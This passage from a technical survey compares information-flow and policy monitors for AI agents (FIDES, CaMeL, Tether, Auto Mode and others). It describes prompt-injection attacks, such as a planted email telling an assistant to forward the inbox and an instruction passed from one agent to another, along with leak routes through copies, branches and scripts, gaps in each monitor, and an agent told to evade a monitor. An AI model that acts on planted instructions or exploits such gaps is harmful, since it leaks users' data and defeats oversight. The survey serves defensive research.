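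Earlier versions of the paper reported much larger gains. One, which called the system PCAS (Policy Compiler for Agentic Systems), reported that the τ²-bench pass rate rose from 48% to 93%. Another, which already used the name FORGE, reported that compliance rose from 58% to 98%. The latest version is the better source because it covers all 164 tasks and adds AgentDojo.

Palumbo and colleagues also had a language model translate the written airline policy into Datalog five times. On three held-out tasks, agents under the translated policies succeeded in 67% to 100% of trials, compared with 100% under the handwritten one. Most failures came from rules that required a reason or a fresh confirmation for every cancellation. The translation process had checked the rules against recorded runs, but none of those runs contained a cancellation that the policy should have allowed, so even a rule that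 refused every cancellation would have passed.

### ToolGuardian's ordered rule

ToolGuardian, by Ravindran and Deochake, also uses logic rules but relies on order. Its main example involves a database tool and a GitHub tool, both harmless on their own. The task permits the agent to read the database and to update a GitHub project, but a third rule considers the two calls together. In shortened form, with the names changed:

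```
risk(W) :-
    precedes(W, A, B),
    reads_sensitive_data(A),
    updates_outside_project(B),
    not has_exception(W).
```

`W` is the workflow, and `A` and `B` are two calls in it. If a sensitive read comes before an external update, ToolGuardian blocks the workflow unless its policy lists an exception for that flow. `precedes` checks only the order of the calls, so the rule would also block an update that doesn't use the database records, such as a change to a project's due date. The exception permits sensitive transfers throughout the workflow, so a workflow allowed to publish sales totals could also publish customer names.

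The database-and-GitHub case is only a worked example in an appendix. The measurements come from 20 scenarios that Ravindran and Deochake designed together with the rules. The logic rules classified all 20 correctly, but so did ordinary Python code and a language model given the full policy. The results therefore don't show that a logic language makes better decisions, although its rules may be easier to audit. When the researchers removed the checks on combinations from the Python version, it still got all 12 single-call scenarios right but allowed four harmful workflows among the other eight.

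## FIDES and CaMeL: security labels attached to data

FORGE finds what may have influenced a call by following a graph back from it. *Information-flow control* needs less bookkeeping. Each piece of data carries a *label* that records how private and how trustworthy it is, and anything made from the data inherits the label. Before a call runs, the monitor only has to read the labels. The technique dates from the 1970s. Microsoft's FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, both from 2025, apply it to AI agents.

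### How labels combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each label two parts. *Integrity* is either trusted or untrusted, and data is untrusted if an attacker could have written it. *Confidentiality* can be a level, such as public or secret, or a list of the people who may read the data. A list suits email, because a message's readers are its sender and recipients.

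Anything that draws on two pieces of data is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2), \qquad \text{trusted} \sqcup \text{untrusted} = \text{untrusted}$$

As in FORGE, anything the model writes may depend on everything it has read so far. The model's output therefore gets the combined label of all that input, called the *context label*.

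At a sink, FIDES has two checks, and a tool that sends data needs to pass only one of them:

- **Trusted action:** the context is trusted, and so is any argument that has to be, such as the recipient.
- **Permitted flow:** every recipient is on the data's list of readers.

A user who asks the agent to send a private file to a new client presumably wants that client to read it, so in a trusted context the agent may send data to people who could not read it before. Once untrusted text has entered the context, the agent can send data only to people who could already read it.

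Suppose the mail assistant works for Ana. Her inbox holds one message from her colleague Ben, one from her client Carla, and one from Eve, an attacker who has planted an instruction to forward the inbox to her. All message text counts as untrusted. Run B then goes as follows:

| Step | Label of the new data | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for a summary of her inbox | trusted, everyone | trusted, everyone |
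| Ben's message enters the context | untrusted, {Ana, Ben} | untrusted, {Ana, Ben} |
| Carla's message enters | untrusted, {Ana, Carla} | untrusted, {Ana} |
| Eve's message enters | untrusted, {Ana, Eve} | untrusted, {Ana} |
| The assistant proposes an email to Eve | untrusted, {Ana} | refused: the context is untrusted and Eve is not a reader |

If Eve's message were the only one in the inbox, the label would be (untrusted, {Ana, Eve}). The assistant could write to her, but it would have nothing private to tell her. Invariant's reply-to-sender rule did not cover the case where the assistant then reads private data with another tool. With labels, that read would remove Eve from the label, so the assistant could no longer write to her.

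Intersecting reader lists also prevents leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's inbox contains a preview of quarterly sales from Priya and a question from Marco, who isn't yet allowed to know the numbers. An agent that has read both messages has the reader list {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't answer Marco on its own, though it could if Priya had copied him on her message.

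### One label for the whole session

The simplest implementation keeps a single label for the session and updates it after every read. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, do this with four levels: Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted. (Chris Schneider of Microsoft AI is not the Schneider who wrote *Enforceable Security Policies*.) Reading a resource at level $C_r$ changes the session's level $C_s$ to $\max(C_s, C_r)$. A resource can also set a flag that forbids sending data outside, and nothing clears the flag until the session ends. They illustrate the system with three scenarios:

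| Agent | What it reads | Session level | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Public documents and a product catalogue | Public | It posts a summary to Slack |
| Data analysis | Public documents and prices, then employee salaries | Confidential | The monitor blocks a cloud upload and ends the session |
| Exfiltration | A restricted legal memo | Restricted | The monitor blocks its next call, to an external service |

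A label policy grows more slowly than a set of sequence rules as tools are added. With five sources and five sinks, covering every pair takes 25 sequence rules, while labels take ten declarations, one per tool.

The disadvantage is that the label never comes back down, so in the second scenario the monitor would block the upload even if it contained only product prices. This system has no integrity label, but when a system keeps one for the whole session, a single untrusted email makes every later action that requires a trusted context fail, much as with Invariant's arrow. With reader lists, even run A fails, because reading the whole inbox leaves Ana as the only permitted reader and the assistant can't reply to Ben.

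Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) unintentionally shows how security labels can interrupt legitimate work. Its example agent sorts GitHub issues, and has one tool for quoting source code in its replies and another for fixing typos. The policy labels every file as private, which blocks public comments once the agent has read a file. It also bars the agent from writing files once it has read an issue. Quoting code and fixing typos would therefore both need a person's approval, even with no attacker present.

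Before a session starts, Schneider and colleagues also check its tools and refuse combinations whose policies conflict. In a catalogue of 16 policies, the default mode refused 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples, while a looser mode refused 42.5% and 60.5%. These percentages depend on how the researchers classified their tools, and no agent attempted a task. In both modes, the policy for sending email conflicts with every other policy in the catalogue. Under the same rules, the check would have refused all three scenarios, including the harmless one, because the database tool is Confidential and Slack sends data outside.

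Schneider and colleagues argue that the strictness is justified because people can notice and fix a wrongly blocked job but can't undo a leak. This is a good argument for an agent that handles payroll, but a weaker one for a mail assistant, which would need fixing several times a day. Schneider and colleagues also suggest splitting long jobs into smaller ones.

### FIDES: keeping the mail out of the planner's sight

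FIDES avoids raising the context label by keeping untrusted text away from the *planner*, the model that chooses the tool calls. When a tool returns data whose label is stricter than the context's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the content, with its label, when it makes the call. If the text has to be read, the planner can send it to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. That model's answer goes into another variable. Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023.

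In run E, where Ana wants a reply to go to her client, the planner could make these calls:

```
read_inbox()
query_llm("Draft an answer to Carla's question", #read_inbox_0)
send_email(to="carla@client.example", body=#query_llm_0)
```

The planner's context contains only Ana's request and some variable names, so it is still trusted. If Ana gave the address in her request, the recipient is trusted too, and the email goes out. In run B, the planner doesn't read Eve's instruction unless it chooses to open the variable with a tool called `inspect`. Opening it changes the context label to (untrusted, {Ana}), and the checks then stop the email to Eve.

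The body of Carla's email is still untrusted. Costa and colleagues note that a planted instruction could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Such an instruction could probably also use the model to get text from Ben's message into the reply to Carla, and the trusted-action check would allow it. Requiring the body to be trusted as well would prevent this but would also block run E again.

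Sometimes the planner needs to learn something from the mail, such as whether anyone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to one item from a fixed list. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it, so a policy may allow even a sensitive action after such an answer. The label records the type of answer but not the number of answers, so twenty yes-or-no answers have the same label as one, although together they can distinguish about a million cases.

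Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed.

| Task suite | No checks | One context label | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding the data recovered roughly half of the task completion lost to the single label in the workspace suite, and a smaller share in banking and Slack. In travel, the single label did not reduce completion because many of the tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, but GPT-4o often made mistakes with the variables. With o1, a reasoning model also from 2024, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks. Averaged over the four suites, the completion rate with FIDES was 8 percentage points higher than with the single label using GPT-4o, and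 16 points higher using o1.

Against the GPT-4o agent with no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With hidden variables but no checks, 21 still succeeded, because the planner could open a variable and continue. With the checks on, none succeeded by the researchers' count, which excluded three cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks.

The zero is weak evidence that a firm would label its own data correctly. The researchers marked as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, so no attack could arrive through a field marked trusted. They also left out restricted answers, which most of the tasks didn't need, so these results don't show how well that feature works.

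### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), doesn't let the planner see tool results at all. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a paper that Shumailov also co-wrote, describe how it works:

1. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the whole job.
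2. An interpreter runs the program and keeps the tool results in the program's variables.
3. A quarantined model, again without tools, does any work that requires reading untrusted text.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and attaches permissions to it, which CaMeL calls *capabilities*. Before each tool call, it checks the arguments' capabilities against a policy.

For run E, the program might look like this:

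```
mail = read_inbox()
from_carla = [m for m in mail
              if m.sender == "carla@client.example"]
reply = quarantined_llm("Draft an answer", from_carla)
send_email(to="carla@client.example", body=reply)
```

Eve's message can't add a call to a program that already exists, but fixing the plan doesn't prevent every leak. If Ana hadn't given Carla's address, the program would have to get it from the inbox, and Eve's message might cause the quarantined model to return Eve's address instead. The program would then run as written and email Eve, so the policy has to stop that call. Peters-Gill and colleagues give the example of a rule against using `send_email` to send anything derived from private data to anyone not allowed to read that data.

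Under that rule, selecting only Carla's messages lets the program send her the reply, provided the interpreter labels each message separately. `reply` then has the readers {Ana, Carla}. A draft based on the whole inbox would have only Ana as a reader, so the interpreter would block it.

Assuming the agent reads the whole inbox and web requests count as public sends, the three approaches compare like this:

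| Run | One context label | FIDES | CaMeL with the reader rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: planted instruction, email to outsider | stops | stops | stops |
| D: planted instruction, data in web address | stops | stops | stops |
| E: Ana gives Carla's address | **wrongly stops** | allows | allows if the draft uses only mail Carla may read |
| E: the address is only in the inbox | **wrongly stops** | allows if the draft uses only mail Carla may read | allows if the draft uses only mail Carla may read |

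This is the first approach so far that can allow run E even when the client's address appears only in the inbox.

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues' summary of the original AgentDojo tests, CaMeL was much more secure than filtering the agent's tools or marking untrusted text, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the drop at up to 30% across the FIDES and CaMeL papers.

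CaMeL seems to reduce task success less with newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles results it hasn't seen, so the researchers first had to document the exact format of every tool's output.

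In the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that filter text or change the prompt, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of Python, whose dynamic types and exceptions make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator gets job applicants' details from a database agent, has them summarised, and asks a notification agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack. The database contains a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address as well.

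The coordinator's planner never sees the planted instruction, but its program pastes the summary containing it into the message for the notification agent. That agent treats the message as its user's request, so its planner reads the instruction and writes a program that also emails the data out. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and labels stay attached to data as it passes between agents.

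They measured the effect on a version of AgentDojo with the tools divided among several agents, using 949 attacked cases per model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

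Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents did so through a message from one agent to another. The tests used no data policies, so they measure only the benefit of fixing the plan in advance. They also show that AgentDojo's standard attacks are now too weak to measure much of a benefit on the newest models, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without an added defense. Peters-Gill and colleagues still warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because attackers who adapt to their target had some success against every frontier model in a large test.

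### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Hiding text from the planner doesn't work when the text contains the task. If Ana says "do what Ben's email asks", the planner can't choose the calls without knowing what Ben wrote. Costa and colleagues put 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in this category: two each in workspace and travel, seven in banking and nine in Slack. In many of the banking failures in their tests, the user asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, opening the file made the context untrusted, and the monitor then blocked the payment.

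CaMeL can handle such a request only if the planner has written a branch for each possibility in advance. FIDES has more options, because its planner can request a choice from a fixed list, such as "schedule a meeting" or "forward the email". It can also read the text and accept the resulting restrictions, which works if the remaining steps are harmless. Otherwise a person has to decide. That seems right when the request is to pay an emailed invoice, since the monitor cannot distinguish a real invoice from a forged one.

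### Who writes the labels

Labels protect data only if someone assigns them correctly, and it isn't always obvious which data an attacker can influence. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change the password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the descriptions of the transactions but showed the planner the amounts, which counted as trusted even though anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount. GPT-4o judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password without breaking any rule.

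Microsoft has built a gateway that adds labels to existing MCP servers. For each tool, a developer must describe the structure of its results, write a function that computes their labels, and write or choose a policy. To reduce this work, Microsoft suggests cautious defaults that treat results from tools that reach the open internet as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. Microsoft's own Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, currently treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. This is riskier for a leak rule, because forgetting to label `read_inbox` would disable the protection without any error. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default.

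Agent Framework has included FIDES as an experimental feature since May 2026. GitHub's MCP server can attach labels to its results if the developer turns the option on. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has an experimental flag for enforcing those labels, but only for some of the server's tools. Archestra, which sells a platform for running agents, describes its own session labels in its documentation, one for trust and one for who may see the data.

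The GitHub labels allow a better defense against the Pacman attack than limiting the agent to one repository. Issues and files from public repositories are labeled public and untrusted, while those from private repositories are labeled private and trusted. The policy blocks public posts only when the context is both untrusted and private. This stops the attack but still lets the agent compare two public repositories, copy a fix between two private ones, or publish release notes for private code if it hasn't read a public issue first. The policy's weakness is that it treats everything in a private repository as trustworthy, even a customer's bug report that an employee has pasted in.

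### What a branch can reveal

Labels follow data that the agent copies or summarises, but they don't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose Ana tells her agent, "If I have a job offer, look up flats in Lisbon, otherwise look up flats here." The agent checks her inbox and then searches a property site. The web address it requests contains nothing from the inbox, but the site's operator can infer from the city whether she has an offer. Under both FIDES and CaMeL, the contents of the mail can affect which call the agent makes.

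Costa and colleagues accept this leak. To prevent it, a monitor would essentially have to forbid every call with publicly visible effects once the agent has read anything secret, which would rule out most useful work. They point out that web browsers and Android privacy tools make the same compromise. This seems reasonable for a mail assistant, since each yes-or-no choice reveals at most one bit and an attacker wants whole messages. It is less reasonable when that one bit is the secret, such as whether a patient has tested positive. A program that repeats the choice for every email in a mailbox could reveal much more.

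### Asking a person to release data

When a call fails the checks, the agent can ask a person to approve it. In a Microsoft example, an agent tries to post to a Teams channel after reading untrusted text. The policy looks up the channel's members, and if some of them aren't allowed to read the content, the approval prompt lists who would newly see it. The user can then see what approval would change, which a prompt like "Allow this tool?" doesn't show. According to Archestra's documentation, its default approval covers one exact call, and its policies can offer to remove secrets from the data as an alternative.

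Kolluri and colleagues argue that labels reduce the number of approval prompts, answering the usual objection that people who see many prompts stop reading them. They also argue that earlier studies unfairly compared a labelled agent that got no human help with an undefended agent that could do anything, whereas products such as GitHub Copilot already ask before most actions with consequences. They counted the approvals that agents running o3-mini, a 2025 model, would need on AgentDojo. One of the agents was Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the labels and policies and can plan around them.

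| Agent | Approvals on completed tasks | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| One context label | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels more than double the number of tasks an agent can finish without asking the user for approval. However, the experiment involved no people and assumed that users would approve every legitimate call and reject every call an attacker wanted. It shows that labels reduce the number of prompts, but it didn't test whether people would read the remaining ones more carefully.

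Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* text, which relabels it as trusted. If Ben emails Ana a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar blanket approval for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. But an endorsement can have much the same effect, since a call from a trusted context is allowed to send private data to new readers. If Ana endorses a list without noticing an eleventh item that Eve added, the assistant can email Ana's inbox to Eve without asking again. With separate approvals, Ana would have seen that email before it was sent.

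## Tether: following labels through files and shell commands

FIDES and CaMeL need a developer to describe what each tool returns. A coding agent does much of its work through one tool, a shell that runs whatever command the model writes, and no description of that tool could list its effects. For example, the call `python check.py` looks the same whether the script counts the rows of a spreadsheet or posts the spreadsheet to a website.

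Tools with a narrower purpose can also do more than their names suggest. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a `write_file` tool that also sends the size of each text to a metrics service. They observed a leak that needed no attacker. A user asked an agent running Claude 4.5 Haiku to start a new project with a configuration file from an old one, then publish the project on GitHub. The agent did both, but the file contained a private API key, which was published with everything else. To catch this, a monitor has to treat the copy as secret, like the original.

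### The same upload, allowed once and refused once

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, reduce the problem to three commands. A machine holds a company's inventory in `servers.csv` and a harmless status report in `report.txt`. The user wants reports to go to GitHub and the inventory to stay off it. With the file names shortened, the agent proposes:

```
curl --json @report.txt https://api.github.com   # 1
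cp servers.csv report.txt                        # 2
curl --json @report.txt https://api.github.com   # 3
```

Command 1 uploads the report. Command 2 copies the inventory over it, and command 3 uploads the file again. The monitor should allow command 1 and refuse command 3, even though they are identical. Cedar can't do that, because it gives identical requests identical decisions. A rule against uploading anything after the agent has touched the inventory would handle these three commands correctly, but it would also block later uploads of unrelated files.

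Tether, from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, keeps a label for each file. After command 2, the report has the inventory's label, and the upload rule checks that label.

### From a shell command to a list of actions

The monitor needs to know what a command does before the command takes effect. For an arbitrary program, the only practical way to find out is often to run it, so Tether runs it somewhere that it can throw away:

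1. Tether starts the command in a disposable layer on top of the real file system. The program can read the existing files, but its changes go into a scratch directory.
2. A tracer records the program's *system calls*, which are its requests to the operating system to open, read or write a file or to use the network. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates this record into a short list of abstract actions, such as `copy(servers.csv, report.txt)`. There are 11 kinds, including reading, writing, copying, deleting and uploading.
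4. The monitor checks each action against the policy and, if it allows the action, updates the labels.
5. If the monitor allows everything, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

The proxy can't hold every network request until step 5, because a program may need a reply before it can continue. Instead, it holds each request only until the monitor has checked the actions so far. If a command makes a permitted upload and then does something forbidden, Tether can discard the file changes, but presumably it can't recall the upload.

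Step 3 involves some guesswork. System calls show that a program read one file and then wrote another, but not whether the data it wrote came from the file it read. Tether assumes it did. It keeps a list of the files each process has read, and passes that list on to any process that receives the first process's output. When a process writes to a file, Tether infers a plain write if the list is empty, a copy if it has one file, and a combination if it has several.

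Whatever a program prints goes back to the model, so when a program prints anything, Tether treats the agent as having read every file on the list. If a script checks the inventory and prints "all rows valid", Tether treats the whole inventory as read.

### Following a label through an intermediate file

The monitor stores a label $\sigma(r)$ for each file $r$ and a context label $T$ for what the model has read. Labels combine as in FIDES, where $\sqcup$ keeps the stricter of two. Leaving out a term for the destination folder, the main updates are:

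| Action | Update |
|---|---|
| The agent reads $r$ | $T \leftarrow T \sqcup \sigma(r)$ |
| The agent writes its own text to $r$ | $\sigma(r) \leftarrow \sigma(r) \sqcup T$ |
| A program copies $s$ to $d$ | $\sigma(d) \leftarrow \sigma(s)$ |
| A program combines $s_1$ and $s_2$ into $d$ | $\sigma(d) \leftarrow \sigma(s_1) \sqcup \sigma(s_2)$ |
| A program uploads $r$ | none, but the policy checks the labels first |

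Suppose the inventory starts with the label Sensitive, every other file starts as Public, and a simple rule allows only Public files to be uploaded. In a longer version of the example, the agent copies the inventory through a temporary file and also handles an unrelated status page.

| Step | Label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | `report.txt` is Public | allow |
| Copy `servers.csv` to `tmp.csv` | `tmp.csv` becomes Sensitive | allow |
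| Copy `tmp.csv` to `report.txt` | `report.txt` becomes Sensitive | allow |
| Upload `report.txt` | no change | **deny** |
| Copy `template.txt` to `status.txt` | `status.txt` is Public | allow |
| Upload `status.txt` | no change | allow |

The rule doesn't name `tmp.csv`, and it would still work after ten copies. None of the copies changes $T$, because the inventory hasn't entered the model's context. A file's label can also drop. If the agent copied the template over `report.txt`, the report would be Public again and the next upload would go through, whereas a label for the whole session stays at the highest level it has reached.

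The same mechanism should catch the leaked API key. If the original configuration file is labelled Secret, the copy inherits the label, and so does the version that Git stores, because Git has to read the copy to store it. The monitor would then block the agent from publishing the repository.

Labels on files could also close a gap in Dogwood, whose history starts empty in each session. If the mail assistant saves the inbox to a file, the file takes on the assistant's context label. A later session that opens the file would take on the same label, provided the monitor keeps file labels between sessions.

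The full policy in the experiments is stricter than the simple rule because it checks $T$ as well as the file's label. This extra check is necessary because a model that has read the inventory could write part of it into the upload command. But once the agent has displayed the inventory, or run the script that prints "all rows valid", the policy blocks every upload to an outside site, including the harmless status page. Tether can therefore be as strict as the single-label systems within one context. Its advantage is greatest when programs move sensitive data without showing it to the model. Sistla and colleagues say that they could easily add a way to lower labels but that their policy didn't need one.

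### Why Dogwood has to spell out each copy

A log of past events contains the information needed to trace the inventory, at least if the agent has separate tools for copying, writing and uploading files. Sistla and colleagues show a Dogwood rule for such tools. It forbids uploading file $x$ if the agent copied the inventory into $x$ in the last 24 hours and hasn't rewritten $x$ since:

$$\neg\,\mathit{write}(x)\;\;\mathrm{since}_{\le 24h}\;\;\mathit{copy}(\texttt{servers.csv}, x)$$

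This handles the three-command example correctly, but it fails when the agent goes through `tmp.csv`, because the last copy into the report no longer comes from `servers.csv`. Catching that takes a second rule, which looks for some intermediate file $y$:

$$\exists y:\; \mathrm{once}_{\le 24h}\big(\mathit{copy}(y, x) \,\wedge\, \mathrm{once}_{\le 24h}\,\mathit{copy}(\texttt{servers.csv}, y)\big)$$

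Three copies need a third rule. If the agent has $m$ tools that can copy data in some way, Sistla and colleagues count $m^j$ combinations for a chain of $j$ copies, so covering every chain of up to $k$ copies takes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} m^j$$

patterns. With three such tools and up to three copies, that is 3 + 9 + 27 = 39. A chain of four would still get through. On AgentCore, the quota of three temporal operators per policy, which AWS sets, would rule out the four-copy version altogether.

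This is a fair criticism of Dogwood, which has no recursion, but it doesn't apply to every rule about past events. FORGE's taint rule is recursive, so it can follow a chain of any length. A label achieves the same thing by storing the result after each step, so the monitor doesn't have to reconstruct the chain at upload time.

Dogwood rules can also avoid counting copies. One option is a catch-all rule that forbids uploading any file written after something reads the inventory. It catches chains of any length, but it also blocks the harmless status page. Another is to keep sensitive files in one folder and forbid both uploading from it and copying files out of it. Every copy then stays in the folder, and plain Cedar could enforce this without any history. The agent could no longer stage sensitive files elsewhere, which may be acceptable. The "multi-hop chain" in AWS's documentation similarly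 combines small rules, with one policy per link, but it requires three named tools to run in order and doesn't follow data between them.

None of this helps much when the agent's only tool is a shell, because each Dogwood event then contains a command as a single string. A condition about the past can match the whole string exactly or accept any string, but it can't search inside the string for a file name. A rule that matches `cp servers.csv report.txt` would miss `cat servers.csv > report.txt`, which does the same thing.

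AWS's Strands Box improves on this with its own shell, which records the files each command reads and writes. A Dogwood rule can then treat "one command read $y$ and wrote $x$" as a copy. Tether makes much the same assumption. However, Box records these events only for commands built into its shell, not for programs such as `tar`, which run separately. Each additional copy also still needs another rule.

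Sistla and colleagues made this comparison without running Dogwood with Strands Box on their test tasks, because Box doesn't support arbitrary Linux programs. It is therefore unclear how many legitimate uploads the catch-all rule would block in practice.

### What the proofs cover

A policy for realistic coding work can contain mistakes. The policy used in the experiments has 24 rules in four groups, plus long lists of exempt paths and hosts. An action must satisfy all four groups, so a permissive rule in one group can't override a denial in another.

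Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy language in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs are about. For the experimental policy, they proved seven invariants, statements that stay true throughout any allowed run. Under one of them, "no exfiltration", Secret data never leaves the local network, and Sensitive data reaches only local hosts and the application's own services, such as its database.

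Each query has the form of a safety property. If $\Pi$ is the policy, $S_0$ the starting labels and $\bar a$ any finite list of actions, the claim is that no list leads to a bad state:

$$\forall \bar a:\; \neg\,\mathrm{bad}\big(\mathrm{exec}_\Pi(S_0, \bar a)\big)$$

A simpler invariant, that Secret data never enters the model's context, shows how a proof can cover runs of any length:

1. At the start, the context label $T$ is at most Sensitive.
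2. Only two kinds of action can change $T$: reading a file and receiving data from the network.
3. The policy allows either one only if the data's label is at most Sensitive.
4. Combining two labels that are at most Sensitive gives a label that is at most Sensitive.

If the invariant holds before an action, it therefore holds afterwards, and after every later action. The published theorem covers the movement of the data itself as well as the labels in the model of actions, so it would fail if some action moved data without its label.

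A language model writes the proofs, and Lean rejects any faulty ones, so nobody has to trust the model. If the invariant is false, the model can look for a counterexample, a sequence of allowed actions that ends in a bad state. Dogwood has no comparable check, and Cedar's analysis considers one request at a time.

The proofs are about lists of abstract actions, so they don't cover commands that Tether translates wrongly. The guarantee depends on the translation code, the tracer, the file layer, the network proxy, the operating system's kernel and Lean itself. To test the translation, Sistla and colleagues generated random chains of file operations, carried out each one by a randomly chosen method, and compared the resulting labels and decisions with the expected ones. Tether blocks shared memory and another way of moving data that bypasses the system calls it traces. In a small test environment,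 an agent told to evade the monitor attacked it repeatedly, and repairs made after the attacks reduced the attack success rate on in-scope actions from 40% to zero.

People must also label the right files. The experimental policy treats an unlisted file as Public and trusted, so if nobody lists `servers.csv`, the agent can upload the inventory even though every theorem still holds. The list of permitted services matters too. A proof that data reaches only approved services would not prevent a leak like EchoLeak, which went through an approved service.

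### Replaying recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recordings of coding agents from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has 88 system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena has over 340 software tasks in 10 simulated production environments. In the attacked runs, the agent had a harmful side task alongside its ordinary one. These recordings represent a malicious or fully hijacked agent, which makes little difference for a monitor designed on the assumption that the model can't be trusted.

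The researchers rebuilt each environment and replayed the recorded commands one by one. The rules were the same throughout, but they set the labels and lists of allowed hosts for each task from its description, without using the side task. Tether stopped all 344 in-scope attacked runs, a detection rate of 100% on those runs. It also stopped 74 of 1,590 benign runs, a benign firing rate of 4.7%. Those 74 stops had three causes:

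| Cause | Benign runs stopped |
|---|---|
| Editing a protected system file, such as `/etc/passwd`, when the task didn't ask for it | 50 |
| Contacting an outside host that the task didn't list | 7 |
| Reading files marked Sensitive or Secret | 17 |

Sistla and colleagues consider the first two kinds correct refusals, though a product could ask the user instead of refusing. Many of the protected edits were side effects of ordinary work, such as installing software. The third kind is harder to fix. A command that searches every file on the machine for a word also opens the secret ones, and system calls don't show whether the agent used anything it found in them.

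The results probably make the policy look better than it is. Its developers had a language model draft the rules, ran them on the benchmark recordings, and revised them until the invariants held and benign runs were no longer blocked too often. They don't report testing the final rules on a held-out set of recordings. A firm writing a policy for new work can expect it to block more benign runs at first. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years to develop.

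The Tether paper also doesn't report how many of the 344 attacks were leaks that required labels to detect. Some may have been edits to protected files, which a per-call rule could catch once system-call tracing revealed the edit. Without results for a version of Tether with tracing but no labels, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Even 4.7% could be a nuisance where attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand were an attack, Tether would stop about 46 harmless runs for every attack it caught.

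### Auto Mode on the same runs

The main alternative for coding agents is to have another model judge each command. In the Auto Mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier checks each tool call for destructive actions before it runs, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic built Auto Mode to spare users from approving every command, as *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and gives this as a reason for turning Auto Mode on by default in several subscription plans.

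Sistla and colleagues tested an open-source implementation of Auto Mode, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. They first used Auto Mode's default rules, then added Tether's policy, labels and lists to its instructions.

| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacked / benign runs stopped | LinuxArena: attacked / benign runs stopped | Both: attacked / benign runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% / 2.3% | 100% / 5.0% | 100% / 4.7% |
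| Auto Mode, default rules | 86.9% / 35.3% | 97.9% / 5.7% | 91.6% / 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 82.4% / 14.7% | 98.6% / 1.7% | 89.2% / 3.5% |

With its default rules, Auto Mode often blocked file edits that the task had explicitly asked for. Giving it the policy fixed many of these mistakes but made it miss more attacks overall, because it sometimes allowed requests to hosts that weren't on the list. Neither version detected attacks hidden inside scripts, where the command line doesn't reveal what the program will do. Auto Mode could also give different answers for the same run.

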